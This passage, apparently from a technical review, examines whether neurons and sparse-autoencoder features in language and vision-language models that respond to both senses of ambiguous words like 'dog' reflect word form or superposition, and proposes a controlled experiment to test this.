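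These numbers are inconsistent. According to the paper, the removal slightly increased the overlap for shared words and decreased it for shared meanings, which would have widened the gap. The sizes of the changes mostly fit if both signs are reversed, so the signs are probably wrong.

Removing directions that separate words from their synonyms should make synonyms look more alike, so the increase in similarity is unsurprising. The finding that 20 directions were enough is more informative. Testing the same directions on words outside the 62 would show whether they represent word identity in general.

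### Neurons that respond alike to both senses

The overlaps describe all of a layer's neurons together. For single neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa use a sense selectivity index,

SSI = |μ_A − μ_B| / σ,

where μ_A and μ_B are the neuron's average activations for the two senses and σ is the typical spread within a sense. Suppose a neuron averages 3.0 when "dog" means the animal and 1.0 when it means the sausage, with a spread of 0.8. Its index is 2.5. Another neuron with averages of 2.0 and 1.8 and the same spread has an index of 0.25. They call a neuron sense-selective if its index is above 2, and sense-blind if the index is below 0.5 and the neuron is more active than the median. Fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective in nearly every layer they report.

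The classification is noisy because it relies on only about ten sentences per sense. At that sample size the standard error is about 0.45, so a neuron with a true index of 0.8 would score below 0.5 about a quarter of the time.

Ait Hou and Hwa tested whether the two groups affect the model differently by replacing the activations of selected neurons with their averages over the dataset. They did this for 53 words in GPT-2, with 142 neurons in each group, and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

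| Neurons replaced | Selective for sense A | Selective for sense B | Sense-blind | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change for sense A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Change for sense B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Difference | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The average difference for the two selective groups is 6.6 times that for the sense-blind neurons. But replacing random neurons changed sense A by 0.64, more than the 0.55 from replacing the neurons selective for it, so only the result for sense B is clearly larger than the noise. The model's accuracy at predicting words that fit the sense, such as "loan" or "river" for "bank", also supports the distinction. It fell from 73% by 8 points without the selective neurons and by less than 1 point without the sense-blind ones.

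### Useful work before the sense is settled

Ait Hou and Hwa claim only that a sense-blind neuron should not count as evidence of superposition, since it represents one word form and not two compressed concepts. They accept the objection that such a neuron is probably useful because it represents the word until the model has worked out which sense applies.

This reply works if sense-blind neurons represent the word. To check this without sense labels, Ait Hou and Hwa looked for neurons that activate steadily across all uses of a word and differently for other words. About 67% of these "form detectors" were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective. But requiring steady activations already excludes most neurons that distinguish the senses, so the check is less independent than it seems.

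Sense-blind neurons can also contain information about the sense when taken together. In one test, a classifier that used only these neurons identified the sense in 42% of cases, compared with 91% for one that used selective neurons. In another test, with 20 nouns in sentences from Wikipedia, the figures were 83.6% and 89.8%. Differences too small to make any one neuron count as selective may add up to a reliable signal across many neurons, so the term "sense-blind" could mislead when applied to a group, though it is reasonable for a single neuron.

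It is hard to judge how much shared words affect existing measurements of polysemanticity. About 57% of the input pairs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons shared a word, but the dataset consisted entirely of ambiguous words. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the standard score to account for form detectors in GPT-2, only 6.5–10.4% of the neurons previously classed as polysemantic changed category. They consider this a lower bound because the correction covered only the 50 strongest form detectors for each word.

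### Autoencoders on words with two senses

Sparse autoencoders don't always separate a word's senses, even though each dictionary entry is supposed to represent one thing. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18–36% of the entries active for the words they tested were sense-blind, depending on the model and layer. In GPT-2, the range was 18–32% for a dictionary of about 32,000 entries and 22–33% for one four times as large.

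Some of these entries may have little to do with word forms. One was sense-blind for 232 words, among them "foot", "church" and "kick", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes lexical form, but an entry active on almost half of all inputs cannot identify a particular word. It more likely represents something general, such as a grammatical property.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, used a simpler test. They took 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, half with the same meaning and half with different meanings. For each pair they checked whether the most active dictionary entry at the word was the same in both sentences. It should be the same if the meaning is the same, and different otherwise. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. They trained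 autoencoders of five sizes on GPT-2:

| Dictionary entries | Accuracy at layer 4 | Accuracy at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | 60.1% | 49.8% |
| 12,288 | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| 24,576 | 65.9% | 63.7% |
| 49,152 | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| 98,304 | 65.8% | 66.9% |

Larger dictionaries helped at first, but going from 24,576 to 98,304 entries made no difference at layer 4 and added three points at layer 6. This agrees fairly well with Ait Hou and Hwa, whose comparison covers a similar range of sizes. Fereidouni and colleagues found less sharing with 65,000 entries than with 16,000, but they measured sharing between labelled concepts such as word classes, and those concepts need not have any words in common.

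A larger dictionary may not separate the two senses, because an entry for the word is useful at any dictionary size. If the states for live and roast chicken share a component c that belongs to the word, an entry for c helps reconstruct both. Such an entry describes the model correctly even though it doesn't distinguish the animal from the food.

It would also cause errors in Minegishi and colleagues' test. If c is the strongest component, the top entry is the same in both sentences, and the test counts the senses as mixed even if the second entry separates them. Something like this may have happened with a public autoencoder for GPT-2. The top entry was the same in 94% of pairs with the same meaning, but different in only 38% of pairs with different meanings. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top entry may have nothing to do with the word's meaning and suggest comparing the whole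 pattern of active entries.

They also report that autoencoders with the plain ReLU did best, with an F1 of 0.76 at layer 4. TopK autoencoders scored 0.62–0.66, and a version of ReLU with a minimum threshold scored up to 0.67. By F1, these alternatives did no better than an autoencoder that never separates senses because its top entry is always the same. Such an autoencoder would label every pair as same-meaning and be right about half of them, for an F1 of 0.67.

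Different meanings of a word had different top entries more often in the deeper layers and in the output of attention. Minegishi and colleagues take this as evidence that attention helps separate senses, and the trace of "hot dog" through Phi-2 fits that reading. But an autoencoder with random activations would also have different top entries for different meanings almost every time. Attention had a lower F1 than the MLP, so its top entries may also have varied more between sentences that use the word in the same sense.

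### Related tests with images

No published vision-language study appears to have varied word and meaning independently to test individual units. The closest studies test whole captions. Dumpala, Jaiswal and Sastry (2024), in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, give a model an image and three captions. Two have the same meaning in different words, while the third is worded more like the first but has a different meaning. Models had difficulty telling changes in wording from changes in meaning, especially for the attributes and positions of objects. *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts* (2024) tested three text-generating models, including GPT-4o, on the same captions. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared paraphrases of captions for 40,000 COCO images with versions in which one word changed the meaning.

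These tests loosely cover two of the four conditions, since their captions share most of their words or most of their meaning. They do not use one ambiguous word in two senses. They also measure answers or whole-caption vectors, which cannot show whether a unit responds to a word or to two concepts. Minegishi and colleagues suggest extending their test to CLIP with optical illusions and other images that have several interpretations. A test of the animal and food senses would not need such images, because a photograph of a hen and one of a roast are each unambiguous.

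A model like the one in *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) would be a convenient place to start. Its output vectors have 55,296 entries, fewer than 1% of which are active for a typical input. Most entries respond to both images and text, so the researchers could name each one by the words that activated it most. The "dog" entry responded to photographs of dogs, logos and pictures of written text. Checking whether it also responds to photographs of hot dogs that contain no writing would be a quick first test.

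Another entry responded to red fruits and various animals early in training, then mainly to rose hips, and finally to both rose hips and dog roses. The final mixture makes sense because hips are the fruit of roses. The early response to animals may have come from the "dog" in the flower's name, but it could also be a coincidence.

### Pictures that contain words

A photograph contains no words unless it shows writing, which CLIP can recognize. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found a "Spider-Man" neuron in CLIP. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, it responds to photographs of spiders, an image of the word "spider", and pictures of Spider-Man. The spider and the superhero share part of a name, but the costume also has a spider on it, so the neuron could be responding to the word, the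 appearance or the theme. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) reports that image generators guided by CLIP sometimes spell out the word in the prompt.

Writing in an image can also override the object. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) shows a picture of a cat that CLIP classifies as a goose because the picture has the word "Goose" on it. The study also found that some attention heads in the image encoder deal mostly with writing and others mostly with objects. Photographs for a test of "dog" and "hot dog" should therefore contain no menus, packaging or signs on food stands.

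### A proposed test for "dog" and "hot dog"

The text part of the experiment would use Ait Hou and Hwa's four conditions:

| What the pair shares | First caption | Second caption |
|---|---|---|
| Word and meaning | A dog on a beach | Another caption about a dog on a beach |
| Word only | A dog on a beach | A hot dog on a plate |
| Meaning only | A hot dog on a plate | A frankfurter on a plate |
| Neither | A dog on a beach | A frankfurter on a plate |

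Researchers would record each unit at the last token of "dog" or "frankfurter" and calculate the ratio. They should record where the model reads the word, not at the position before it, which Parekh and colleagues used. Adding "a hot frankfurter" would control for the preceding word "hot" by showing how much it contributes to the overlap. The scene should also vary independently of the object, with a hot dog on the beach as well as on a plate.

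A neuron active for "dog" in both senses but not for "frankfurter" probably responds to the word. If it is also active for "frankfurter" and "hound", the word "dog" cannot explain its activity, and the neuron is a better candidate for representing both concepts. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found neurons that respond to both text and visual tokens, usually with matching concepts. These would be good neurons to test because researchers could also check them with photographs.

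The image part would use photographs of dogs and hot dogs that contain no writing. A shared word form in the input then cannot cause overlap, but at least two other things can. The first is shared visual content, as with dachshunds and sausages. Researchers could control for this using the similarity calculation in the MonoSemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They would match each dog–hot dog pair with a pair of unrelated objects whose embeddings are equally similar in an encoder trained without captions, then compare the overlaps.

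The second cause is training on captions, which may have moved dogs and hot dogs closer together. If so, the overlap should be larger in CLIP than in DINOv2. The measurement should use the image encoder rather than the language model behind it, where some visual tokens already have "dog" as their top-scoring word.

Images and text also need separate ratios. Dhimoïla and colleagues found a few strongly active entries in CLIP's vectors that mainly mark an input as an image or text. These entries could hide a smaller difference between animal and food when a photograph is compared directly with a caption.

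"Chicken" avoids the problem with "hot". In models that write text, the words "The chicken" would follow a photograph of either a hen or a roast. For the condition with a different word and the same meaning, "The hen" would follow the photograph of the hen.

A unit that responds to both senses of "chicken" could also represent the species, a single concept that applies to both the bird and its meat. This third explanation has to be ruled out. A unit for the species should also respond to "hen" and "drumstick", whereas a unit for the word form should not.

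The words "pig" and "pork" provide a further control because they are related in the same way as the two senses of "chicken" but are different words. If the two senses of "chicken" overlap more than "pig" and "pork" do, the shared word is the likely reason. The same comparison with photographs would test the influence of captions. If hens and roast chickens overlap more than pigs and roast pork in CLIP but not in DINOv2, training on the shared word has probably affected how CLIP represents the pictures.
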